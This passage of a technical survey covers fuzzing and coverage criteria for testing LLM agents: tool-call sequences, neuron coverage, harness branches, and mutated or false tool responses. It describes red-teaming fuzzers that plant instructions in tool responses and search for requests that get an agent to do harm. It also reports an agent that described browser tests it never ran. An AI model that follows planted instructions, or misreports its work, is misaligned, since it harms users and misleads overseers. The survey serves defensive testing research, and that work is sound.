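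The number of failures differed much more. *FLARE* found 56 failures other than crashes, while the other fuzzers reported only crashes. Much of this difference must come from the oracle, because *FLARE* uses language models to compare each run with a specification and the other fuzzers don't. With Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1 for the analysis, coverage fell to 90.6% between agents and 81.6% within them, but the number of failures rose to 67. The new model also drew up new lists, so the coverage figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, coverage was a poor guide to how many failures the tests would find.

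A fuzzer for agent memory gives clearer evidence on this point. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, study agents that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve some of them for each new request. Their fuzzer, U-Fuzz, rewords the request, changes what it asks about, or updates or deletes stored facts. It then checks whether the agent still uses the right ones. A request is worth keeping for the next round if it meets either of two conditions:

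- The agent retrieved at least one fact that no earlier test in the round had reached.
- The ranked list of retrieved facts differs from every earlier list in the round.

The first condition is redundant, because a list that contains a newly reached fact can't match any earlier list. In effect, U-Fuzz keeps every test with a new ranked list, much as VeriGrey keeps every failed text with a new sequence. The number of newly reached facts affects only the order in which U-Fuzz explores the tests it has kept:

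priority = (share of retrieved facts that are new + 1 if the list is new) / 2

For a reworded request that should mean the same as the original, U-Fuzz includes a third term in the average that measures how much the ranking changed. If the agent retrieves five facts, two of them for the first time, and the ranking changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the priority is (0.4 + 1 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.57.

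Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with a fuzzer that rewards only newly reached facts. After 8,000 runs on one benchmark, the results for two of the four memory systems were as follows:

| Memory system | Fuzzer | Stored facts reached | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Coverage only | 59% | 27.7 |
| Mem0 | U-Fuzz | 62% | 45.3 |
| Graphiti | Coverage only | 47% | 30.3 |
| Graphiti | U-Fuzz | 46% | 62.0 |

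The figures are averages over three repetitions. On Graphiti, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures while reaching slightly fewer facts. Reaching a fact once evidently isn't enough to show whether the agent uses it correctly. Similarly, calling a tool once may reveal little about how the agent will handle the tool's other responses. However, the comparison tested memory rather than tool calls, and part of U-Fuzz's lead may come from its systematic schedule for applying mutation operators.

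*T-MAP* (2026) also uses transitions between tools to guide its search for requests that get an agent to do harm. It assumes the user is malicious, so it doesn't alter tool responses either. Its tool-call graph has a node for each tool and a link for each transition, and each link stores how often the transition succeeded, how often it failed, and why. The language model that writes new requests can then reuse transitions that have worked and avoid combinations of tools that usually end in an error. VeriGrey instead rewards a transition the first time it occurs.

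In tests on five MCP environments with GPT-5-mini as the agent, 57.8% of the best requests that *T-MAP* found led the agent to complete the harmful action. A simpler search that evolved requests without analysing the tool calls reached 32.5%. *T-MAP* also has a language model diagnose why earlier requests worked or failed, so the graph alone may not explain the difference.

### Deciding when a test suite is sufficient

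VeriGrey's store of sequences can show that a run was new, but not how much remains to be tested, because the number of possible sequences is unlimited. Developers need a measure with a fixed total to compare two sets of tests or decide when to stop.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, take the total from what developers declare in their code. In a system of several agents, the code specifies which agents exist, which tools each may use and which agents can hand work to which others. From this they derive four lists of items to test: agents, permitted uses of tools, forbidden uses of tools, and handovers. For each list,

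coverage = items that at least one test has exercised / items on the list

An airline's customer-service system, for example, has one agent that directs requests, one that answers questions and one that changes seats. It has two tools, each permitted for one agent and forbidden for the other two. With four possible handovers, the lists contain 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 items.

An agent that never had a reason to use a tool hasn't shown that it would obey a ban on using it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a forbidden use as covered only if the test recorded an attempt, a refusal or a similar event. They have a language model write a request that tempts the agent to break the rule. If the request doesn't exercise the intended item, the model is given the result and tries again, up to five times.

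The tests covered ten systems running on GPT-4.1 mini. They exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool uses (72%) and 36 of 48 handovers (75%), and agents attempted 23 of 248 forbidden uses. The two coverage rates are uncertain because the same paper also reports totals of 65 tool uses and 41 handovers for these systems. Each test ran only once, under a single configuration, and an agent that avoided a forbidden use might attempt it in another run.

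Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change to its model, prompt or tools:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available |
| Paths | Distinct paths observed / estimated number of possible paths |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states observed and λ is the number expected |
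| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried / extreme values listed |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support |

The overall score is the fifth root of the product of the five measures, so a zero in any one makes the score zero. A path is the order of the agent's actions and tools, without their arguments. A state combines the agent's position in its workflow with its stored values and recent conversation, and similar states count as one.

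Since nobody can list every possible path, Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here d is the number of distinct paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If tests reveal 20 distinct paths, 12 of them seen once and 4 seen twice, the estimated total is 20 + 144/8 = 38, and coverage is 20/38, or 53%. When many paths are seen only once, many others probably remain unseen.

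Suppose arguments also counted, and 100 runs produced 92 sequences that occurred once and 4 that occurred twice. The formula would then give an estimate of 96 + 8,464/8 = 1,154 sequences, and coverage would be about 8%. At two and a half minutes per run, the tester would be unlikely to cover the rest.

Full coverage shows that tests have exercised an agent's declared structure, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh explicitly say it doesn't show that the results were correct or safe. Bhardwaj argues that tests with higher coverage should find more faults, but this depends on assumptions about how the faults are distributed. The results for agent memory are a reason to be cautious about them.

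### Where the comparison with branches breaks down

A new branch contains untested code that may have a bug, but a new tool-call sequence need not involve anything untested. For example, an agent that reads two files in the opposite order, or repeats a search with a better keyword, produces a new sequence but probably doesn't add any risk.

The number of possible sequences makes this worse. An agent with ten tools that makes up to five calls has 10 tools, 100 transitions between tools and 111,110 sequences to cover. With a budget of 100 runs, a fuzzer that counts only tools soon runs out of new behaviour to reward, while one that counts whole sequences may find something new in almost every run. AFL avoids the second problem by tracking moves between neighbouring pieces of code instead of the program's whole path, and the closest equivalent for an agent is tracking transitions between tools.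 VeriGrey uses tools, transitions and sequences to decide how many variants of a text to generate, but it adds a text to the pool if it produces any new sequence.

An agent can also produce new sequences by chance. If it does so in three runs out of ten without any interference, a useless variant has a 30% chance of looking interesting. VeriGrey can't rule this out because its initial store contains just one run for each planted text. A tester could first run the agent several times on unaltered responses and store every sequence that occurs. Any new sequence after that would be more likely to result from the mutation.

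False data is a more basic problem, because an agent can use a false value as though it were true without changing its sequence of calls. Suppose a flight search returns a price of 120 in the wrong currency. An agent that overlooks the mistake searches, compares and books as usual. An agent that notices it may search again or consult another site, which produces a new transition. VeriGrey's rule would then keep a false response that the agent questioned and discard one that it believed, so novelty may steer the fuzzer away from the false data that fools agents.

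Recording arguments solves only part of the problem. The booking call might look new because it contains the false price, but a correct price that differed from earlier ones would look just as new. If the agent only reports the price to the user, there may be no further call to record. Bhardwaj acknowledges a related weakness in tool coverage, which measures whether an agent used a tool but not how it used it.

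VeriGrey's tests couldn't reveal this problem because their attack goals are actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, which usually require a tool call that the user's task does not. Tool-call feedback is therefore better suited to finding planted instructions than the silently wrong data that caused the most damage in ToolMaze. A fuzzer can still detect a failure caused by wrong data if its oracle checks the final answer, but tool-call feedback won't help it find the next such failure.

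For false data, a fuzzer could instead search later calls and the final answer for the value it altered. SEFZ's graphs already record when data from one event enters another, which would also catch some cases where the agent converts or combines the value first. A fuzzer could also compare final answers. U-Fuzz did this when Meng and colleagues hid the retrieved facts from it, keeping requests whose answers differed enough in meaning from earlier ones. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it still found more failures than two simpler methods. But such a comparison may not distinguish two answers that differ only in a price.

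## The case for measuring the model's neurons or the harness's branches

Tool calls and answers show only what an agent does. Some researchers apply the idea of code coverage to a different part of the system. One proposal measures coverage of the model's neurons. Another still measures branches in the harness, but only those whose outcome depends on what the model or a tool returned.

### Neuron coverage

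A neuron in a neural network is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives into one output. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage because code coverage told them almost nothing about such networks. In most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They define

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

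A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0. In a toy example, a network of eight neurons distinguishes cars from faces, and a picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a second picture activates four neurons, including one that the first did not, coverage rises to 6/8, or 75%, and a fuzzer would keep the second picture because of that new neuron.

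DeepXplore calculates how to change an image so that it activates a previously inactive neuron and makes several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement serves as the oracle. In one case, a self-driving model correctly steered left in one image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version. This search is harder with text, because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can.

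Language models raise another difficulty. They write one token at a time, and each neuron gives a new output at every step. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, therefore propose three ways to count a neuron:

- Instant coverage counts it if its output exceeds the threshold at any step.
- Frequent coverage counts it if this happens at more than r steps.
- Top-k coverage counts it if it is among the k most active neurons in its layer at any step.

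For example, suppose a neuron's outputs over five tokens are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Instant coverage counts the neuron, and frequent coverage counts it if r is 1 but not if r is 2. *LeCov* has six other criteria. Four describe the model's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next, and two describe how uncertain the model is about its next token.

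Xie and colleagues used these criteria to guide a fuzzer that changed words in prompts and looked for false or toxic answers. On LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, an average of 76% of its tests caused a failure, compared with 57% for three other methods. On Vicuna, another open model, the figures were 49% and 43%.

Instant coverage usually did best, which is surprising because, in a separate test, prompts from one category of question had already activated 91% of LLaMA2-7B's neurons, so a fuzzer would soon have few new ones to reward. Another method used the same mutations but kept prompts at random, so which prompts are kept does seem to matter. But the mutations deleted and swapped words, which can change a question's meaning, and the coverage rule may have favoured more garbled prompts.

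### What neuron coverage adds

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage more strictly in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They studied seven criteria on six models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one with a harmless change and one with a similar change that made the model give a different answer. For example, when the task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer.

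If neuron coverage were sensitive to errors, the second set should have raised it much more than the first, but the average difference was only about 0.3 percentage points (the paper gives both 0.28% and 0.32%). One criterion counts neurons whose output leaves the range seen in training. In models built like GPT-2 and LLaMA, harmless changes raised it by 21.6 points and harmful ones by 22.1. The original criterion distinguished the two better in these models when the threshold was high, rising 1.9 points for harmless changes and 4.1 for harmful ones. Mostly, though, coverage rose because the text was new, whether or not the model got it wrong.

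Ren and colleagues then used three of the criteria to guide a fuzzer, separately and together. Each search produced 10,000 texts:

| What the fuzzer rewarded | Texts that changed the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neurons above a fixed threshold | 1,604 |
| Neurons above their training range | 1,801 |
| Neurons above or below their training range | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

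Combining the criteria raised the yield by a modest 4.56 percentage points, which amounts to 29% more failures from the same number of runs. Measuring coverage also adds little time compared with running an agent. The slowest search took about 265 seconds for classification and 7,702 seconds for translation and summarisation, or less than a second per text, whereas a single agent run can take minutes.

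Some newer criteria are unsuitable for a fuzzer for a different reason. One is NLC, which measures how neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticises it because adding a test can lower its value and the result can depend on the order of the tests. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, NLC on Llama-2 fell from 0.180 to 0.177 when they added 5,000 texts that the model got wrong. A fuzzer using such a measure might keep or discard the same input depending on when the input was tried.

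Neuron coverage is better at measuring how varied a set of tests is. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it correctly ranked three sets of texts by how varied each was. Developers could use it to choose a varied sample from a large collection of tool responses, even if it can't identify which ones will mislead the agent.

### Why neurons are hard to use with agents

The most immediate obstacle to measuring neuron coverage in a closed model is that only its maker can do it. Developers who use GPT-5.5 or Claude through the maker's service receive text and tool calls, but not the outputs of the model's neurons. They would have to search on an open model and hope that the results carry over, but AgentVigil's attacks on o3-mini worked poorly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

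The models tested so far are also small. Ren and colleagues tested models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. Qwen-3 235B, one of VeriGrey's targets, has more than 30 times as many parameters as the largest of these. The criteria behaved similarly from BERT to LLaMA, but that doesn't show they would do so at the size of current models.

Small changes to a tool's response are also harder to detect in long conversations. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. If an agent's conversation has 5,000 tokens and the fuzzer changes one token in a price, that token contributes directly to only about one five-thousandth of the average. *LeCov*'s instant coverage avoids averaging, but in a conversation that long, most neurons will probably exceed the threshold somewhere, whatever the tool returned. A tester could instead measure only the tokens that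 the model writes right after reading the altered response. Neither team tried this, and neither tested agents or tool responses.

Some evidence suggests that a more selective measure could help with attacks. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports clear differences in neuron coverage between ordinary requests and jailbreaks. *RACC* (2026) measures coverage only over the internal representations related to safety, so activity unrelated to an attack should count for less. Both papers study harmful requests to a model, and planted instructions in a tool response may produce different internal activity.

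### Branches that depend on the model

Harness code is easier to measure because any developer can instrument their own. The objection to ordinary branch coverage was that much of the harness runs the same way whatever the model decides, so *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* separates the code that depends on the model's output from the rest.

Its analysis program marks every call to a model as a source. It then follows the returned value through assignments, function calls and data structures, and marks each statement that uses the value or runs only because of it. The program repeats this until it finds no more statements to mark. In ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands, the marked code made up on average 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches.

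The agents' own test suites covered only 41% of these branches on average, from 7% in RD-Agent to 83% in Kimi Code. The researchers also planted artificial bugs in the marked code, and the tests caught about a third of them.

The researchers examined 700 branch conditions by hand to find out which decisions the tests missed. A condition is fully covered only if the tests exercise every outcome. For example, if the harness shortens any output above a certain length, the tests need both a short output and a long one. The tests fully covered only 25.57% of the conditions and never reached 49.86%.

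Of the conditions that check what came back from a tool or the environment, 20.57% were fully covered and 55.43% were never reached. Of those that check the model's tool calls, 43.42% were fully covered. This is probably because developers can see from a tool's schema which arguments to try, while the tool's responses depend on everything that has happened in the run so far.

These figures may leave out some of the code that handles tool responses. The analysis starts from calls to the model, so a tool's result counts only if it depends on something the model produced, such as the arguments of the call. If the harness reads a configuration file on its own at startup, the code that checks the file may not count. A fuzzer for tool responses should mark every tool result as a source, as well as every model call.

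### Mutations that would reach the untested branches

The researchers didn't mutate tool responses, but their categories of conditions suggest which mutations to try. The percentages in the table cover all 700 conditions, including those that check the model's own replies.

| What the harness checks | Share of conditions | Fully covered | Tool response that could reach an untested outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
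| Whether a field exists and has the right type | 47.1% | 22.1% | A result with no currency field, or a list in place of text |
| Whether a value matches | 33.3% | 30.5% | An unexpected status, such as "pending" instead of "confirmed" or "failed" |
| Whether something is too large or too small | 15.3% | 18.7% | An empty result, or one so long that the harness truncates it |
| Whether a policy permits an action | 4.3% | 50.0% | Text that leads the model to request a forbidden action |

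Testing code that recovers from errors requires a sequence of responses. Tests fully covered only 9 of the 51 conditions in such code. A proxy could return an error twice and then a valid result to test whether a retry works. It could also return an error every time to test whether the harness ever stops retrying.

Bug reports show that responses like these cause real failures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI that appear only when the model behaves in a particular way and the harness handles it badly. In CrewAI, a user asked for one database record and the agent retrieved ten thousand, which made the next request to the model too long and crashed the agent. In Codex, the harness stopped a command that had timed out, but a process the command had started kept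 running. The harness kept waiting for that process's output and never recovered. A proxy that only edits text could reproduce the first bug but not the second, which needs a real process that outlives its parent.

Aiming tests at untested branches does find bugs. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* also presents HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code that depends on the agent's model. HarnessTester found 88 previously unknown bugs in recent versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by submission. In Browser Use, for example, the harness removed passwords from its saved history but missed any inside a nested list.

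A search for uncovered branches also needs realistic inputs. When given the faulty function, HarnessTester found 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. A version with no guidance on the formats and sequences of events the harness expects found 15, and the better of two general-purpose test generators found 2. Some false alarms came from impossible inputs, such as a tool call without its required command. A fuzzer that deletes fields at random will raise similar alarms unless someone checks whether the real tool, or an attacker, could send such a response.

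### Failures that leave no trace in the branches

Even the selected branches may not show which tool the agent chose, because a harness can look up every tool in a table and run it with the same line of code. Recording only which branches ran also misses repetition. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini CLI tried to replace text that wasn't in the file. The tool reported no match, and the agent reread the file and tried a similar edit again and again. The first failure may execute a new branch, but each later one runs the same code. A fuzzer would have to count how often each branch runs, or look at the tool calls, to detect the loop.

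The most common symptom in Chen and colleagues' collection of 255 bugs was a silent error, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. Silent errors accounted for 108 of the bugs, and the true share may be higher because users can only report errors they notice. In two-thirds of the silent errors, the model ignored an instruction or made up a claim, but its output was in a valid format. One Codex user received a detailed account of browser tests that the agent had never run. The harness handles such output the same way as correct output, so branch coverage can't guide a fuzzer toward these errors.

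A flight price in the wrong currency poses the same problem. If the harness doesn't check currencies, it runs the same branches whether the agent accepts the price or flags it. Neuron coverage may rise because the input is new, but it may rise just as much for a correct price. If the currency field is missing, a harness that checks for it will run a different branch, and branch coverage will record this the first time it happens.

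A tester can therefore split the work. Testing the harness's branches doesn't require a live model, because recorded or invented replies can stand in for the model's output, as they did in Xu's experiments on crashes. Such tests can run through thousands of malformed, empty and oversized responses with little compute. The tester can then save runs of the complete agent, which take more compute, for responses that the harness accepts and the model has to handle.

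## Whether to change a response's format, its error wording or its meaning

Testing how the model interprets a response requires running the whole agent, so a tester has to decide which changes are worth trying. Some researchers rename or rearrange the data without changing its meaning, some replace it with an error message, and others keep the format but insert false values.

### One flight response and its variants

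Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Paris to Rome on 14 December if it costs less than €150. The search tool finds only one flight, which costs €180, so the agent should book nothing and explain why. The tool returns this response:

```json
{
  "flights": [
    {
      "flight_number": "XY123",
      "departure": "2026-12-14T09:40:00+01:00",
      "price": 180,
      "currency": "EUR"
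    }
  ]
}
```

The tool's output schema requires every field and limits the values:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["flights"],
  "properties": {
    "flights": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["flight_number", "departure", "price", "currency"],
        "properties": {
          "flight_number": {"type": "string"},
          "departure": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
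          "price": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
          "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"]}
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A tester can derive three groups of variants:

| Group | Change | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The price is the text "180" | The harness rejects the whole result |
| Invalid | The currency is missing | The agent guesses the currency |
| Invalid | The text stops after "price": 18 | A harness that repairs broken JSON reads a price of €18 |
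| Valid but unusual | The price is 0 | The agent books a "free" flight |
| Valid but unusual | The list of flights is empty | The agent says there are no flights |
| Valid but unusual | The departure is 14:25 in a time zone 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC | The agent gives 14:25 as the local time, although it is 09:40 in Paris |
| Valid but false | The price is 120 | The agent books a flight that is over the limit |

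### What a grammar can generate

A fuzzer can produce the unusual variants from the schema alone by choosing values at the edge of what it permits, such as the minimum price of 0, an empty list or a date in an unusual time zone. Grammar-based fuzzing normally yields only valid data, so the fuzzer has to break one rule at a time to get invalid variants. It can delete each of the five required keys in turn, give a field the wrong type or set a price below the minimum. Truncation doesn't need a grammar, because the fuzzer can cut the finished text.

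The false price is harder to create. The schema permits 120, but also 0.37 and nine billion, and it doesn't indicate which fares are believable or which one is true. To create this variant on purpose, a tester needs the real price, a realistic range of fares and the user's limit. The limit matters because a false price of €170 would lead to the same decision as the real one, so the agent could accept it without making a wrong booking.

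Whether the unusual variants are accurate also depends on facts outside the schema. The empty list is false because a flight exists, but an agent that reports no flights couldn't have known that. If the tester first removes the flight from a simulated booking system, the empty list becomes true. The time zone variant is already true, so any wrong departure time is the agent's error.

An agent can misread a correct response if the documentation is wrong. One of Xu and colleagues' edits switches a documented indexing convention, such as whether a list counts from 0 or 1. Similarly, if a description wrongly said that prices were in cents, an agent would read a price of €180 as €1.80.

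Real services return false empty lists too. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a search API that filters by seniority and number of employees. A search for "vp" with the employee range "51,200" found 28,417 records, but the same search with "vice_president" found none. Writing the range as "51-200" gave 160,884 records, the same number as leaving the range out, so the server evidently ignored it. All four responses reported success.

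This suggests an easy way to create believable false data without a grammar. A proxy could record the tool's real response to a neighbouring request, such as flights on 15 December, and return it when the agent asks for 14 December. If the tester also changed the date in each departure time, the response would be valid and realistic, and wrong only for this request.

A richer grammar could include some knowledge of the task. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system that finds vulnerabilities in programs, uses a language called Testlang. Testlang builds on JSON Schema but can also describe relationships between fields and call custom Python code to generate realistic content. It could express that a flight lands after it takes off, or that a fare lies between €50 and €400, but someone would still have to supply those rules.

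No published fuzzer appears to generate tool responses from a grammar. *ToFu* comes close, but it generates valid arguments for the agent's tool calls, not the responses to them. Researchers who alter responses usually edit real ones with fixed rules, as MCP-Injector does, or have a language model write them.

### Changing the format

A format change can also keep the meaning intact. The most systematic tests of this come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They define three strengths:

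- Mild changes affect only naming style, such as flightNumber instead of flight_number.
- Medium changes also alter the format of dates, times and numbers and wrap the response in an extra layer.
- Severe changes add abbreviations, such as flt_no for the flight number or Y for basic economy. They also flatten or nest the data and insert irrelevant text.

In one medium example, a flight's departure time changes from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and its status from "confirmed" to "CONFIRMED". The key names also change, which would break the tool's old schema, so a realistic test has to update the schema too. Rabanser and colleagues also rename the parameters in the tool's definition, then translate the agent's calls back to the original names before running them, so the tool still works.

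They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 general research tasks from GAIA. Their measure is

environment robustness = accuracy with changes / accuracy without changes (at most 1)

An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 57% after the changes scores 0.95. Most models scored close to 1 on the airline tasks and nearly as well on GAIA. Rewording the user's request revealed much larger differences between models.

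These results suggest that ordinary format changes are a poor use of a small testing budget, at least with recent models. But Rabanser and colleagues ran only the medium strength, so their study doesn't show whether abbreviations and irrelevant text would do more harm. The airline test is also so small that each task changes accuracy by about four percentage points. On GAIA, the changes affected the question as well as the tool's output, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of changing the output.

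An older experiment allows a rough comparison with other kinds of change. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how models fill in a tool's parameters. They collected 600 successful runs from each of four models and applied 15 changes to each run. Six altered the tool's documentation, four the user's request and five the data a tool returned. They checked whether the model still supplied the same arguments.

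The table shows how often an argument no longer matched the task:

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response: different naming style (camel case) | 19.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Response: meaningless key names | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Response: broken JSON | 19.2% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| Documentation: wrong parameter types | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |
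| Request: first detail removed | 58.2% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 41.7% |

Ordinary variation between runs probably explains most of the harm that changes to responses seem to cause for the two GPT models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, all five changes gave rates between 18% and 21%, whether they altered the naming style or destroyed the JSON. A second run on unaltered input would have settled the question, but the results don't include one.

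GPT-4o mini left out necessary information in 9.5% of runs when it received broken JSON, compared with 5% to 6% after the other changes to responses.

The documentation and the user's request clearly mattered more than the tool responses in this experiment. But removing a detail from the request is hardly a fair test, because the agent then can't know the right argument and should ask for it. Xiong and colleagues changed all three sources of information but never put a plausible false value in a response, so their results can't show whether a response's format or its meaning matters more.

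### Changing an error message and where it appears

Rabanser and colleagues also report that most models cope well when tool calls fail, which seems to contradict the steep losses in earlier experiments. Their injector probably explains part of the difference. It picks 20% of calls for a fault, but according to their pseudocode, it then makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent receives anything. These succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

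0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

An agent that makes ten calls has about an 81% chance of encountering no faults. Truncated, malformed and empty responses make up a tenth of the faults and occur in about one call in 500.

When an error does reach the model, its position in the conversation can change what the agent does next. Harnesses normally put it in a tool message, the part of the conversation that contains tool results. *Same Error, Different Recovery* compares this with a note that restates the error in a user message, as if it came from the user's side of the conversation. It tests three kinds of error:

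- After a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the agent should repeat the call.
- After a fixable error, such as an empty field that needs text, it should correct the call.
- After an unrecoverable error, such as denied access, it should stop and tell the user.

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios and six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared in the tool message, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it in 98%. When the researchers moved the error to a note in the user's message, the five other models almost always took the right action on temporary and fixable errors, even without advice about what to do.

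Moving the error also removed the failed call from the conversation, so either change could explain the improvement. A second experiment, with 13 models of up to 70 billion parameters, separated the two effects. When the note was in a new user message, keeping the failed call improved results by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, so the note's position seems to matter more.

The right place to report an error also depends on the model. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the errors stayed in the tool message. It stopped after 2% when the researchers removed the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message, and after 100% when they kept the call and put the note in a new message. Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem, and even an explicit order not to call any more tools had no effect in 60 attempts.

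A proxy can change an error's wording, but the harness normally decides where the error appears, so the same proxy and model can produce very different failure rates in two harnesses. The earlier finding that gpt-oss-120B kept attributing tool errors to its own parameters may also depend on the harness, because a different one might have reduced those pointless retries.

The position of an error also affected success on complete tasks, though in only one of two benchmarks. The researchers left the agents unchanged and modified the inference engine, the software that runs the model, to detect errors and add advice in a new user message. This raised success on visible errors in ToolMaze by 14.2 percentage points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with models of 32 to 70 billion, even though the engine's rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. On 24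 longer tasks from another benchmark, the change made no measurable difference.

Evidence about the effect of error wording is mixed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites one study in which a model repaired 36 of 50 tasks when given a list of permitted alternatives, up from 14 without it, and another in which raw database errors worked about as well as more detailed feedback. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) finds that a brief explanation of what went wrong turned most failures into successes. Real tools often don't provide one. *Same Error, Different Recovery* also cites an audit of MCP servers in which structured error fields flagged 18 of 21 failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

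To test error wording, a fuzzer could start with a detailed message and remove one piece of information at a time. It might first remove the advice to retry, then the cause, and finally everything except the status code. If the agent fails only after the cause is removed, the tool's developer knows that the message has to include it.

### Changing the meaning

A false value comes with no error message, so the agent has to notice the problem from the content. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly, by giving 14 models altered output from three tools.

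Agents used the first tool, a web search, to answer 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to fit a chosen false answer. If the question was who is chancellor of Germany, the false answer might be Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, "11", the answer to a different question, or Teslan Fengrave, an invented name.

The second tool was another language model that summarised documents, and its summaries contained a false claim. The third ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided each number it printed by

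r = 1 + p/100

and reversed the sign in half of the problems. They drew p from 1 to 100 for small errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. With p = 50, for example, 180 could become 270, 120, −270 or −120.

They measured adoption, the agent's use of a false value as though it were true:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer uses the false content / runs in which a tool returned it

| Tool | False content | Average adoption rate |
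|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd value | 36.9% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% |
| Summaries | A main claim replaced | 40.1% |
| Summaries | A false claim added | 27.3% |
| Code | Small numerical error | 35.5% |
| Code | Large numerical error | 24.5% |

Agents adopted plausible search answers more than five times as often as unrelated ones. A fuzzer that draws random values from a schema will mostly produce values that agents reject, so it may badly underestimate how easily false data can mislead them. Working out which false values are plausible, such as €120 instead of nine billion, is therefore worth the effort.

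A high adoption rate can be reasonable, because people give agents a search tool to find facts that the model can't supply itself. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. Plausible false results still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases with web search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code. For instance, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without the tool, but several switched to Albert II when given the altered results.

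Stronger models had the same weakness. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible false answers. In 33% to 40% of cases, they abandoned a correct answer they could otherwise give.

The damage grew when a task needed two tools. In 54 tasks, agents had to find a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. Average accuracy fell from above 98% with correct responses to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false ones.

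Pasting tool responses into an ordinary prompt isn't a reliable way to save money on testing, because models can react differently to the same output when it comes from a tool. Six models adopted 40.2% of false calculations that came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared as information from the user. The source made little difference for search results and summaries.

Agents often seemed to notice false results but rarely warned the user. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning. An agent that expresses doubt in its reasoning may still pass on the false value, so an oracle has to check the final answer.

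The models' doubts leave signs that a fuzzer could use. Nearly every model made more calls when the code tool returned false numbers, so false data does sometimes change the tool-call sequence. In three open models, a simple classifier could also distinguish false from correct results almost perfectly from the model's internal activity after the first response. The models could often solve these arithmetic problems themselves, so the method may not work for data they can't check, such as an airfare.

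### What prompts and labels changed

Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt with six of the models: to compare tool responses with what the agent already knew, to verify conflicting responses with further tool calls, and to tell the user about any conflict.

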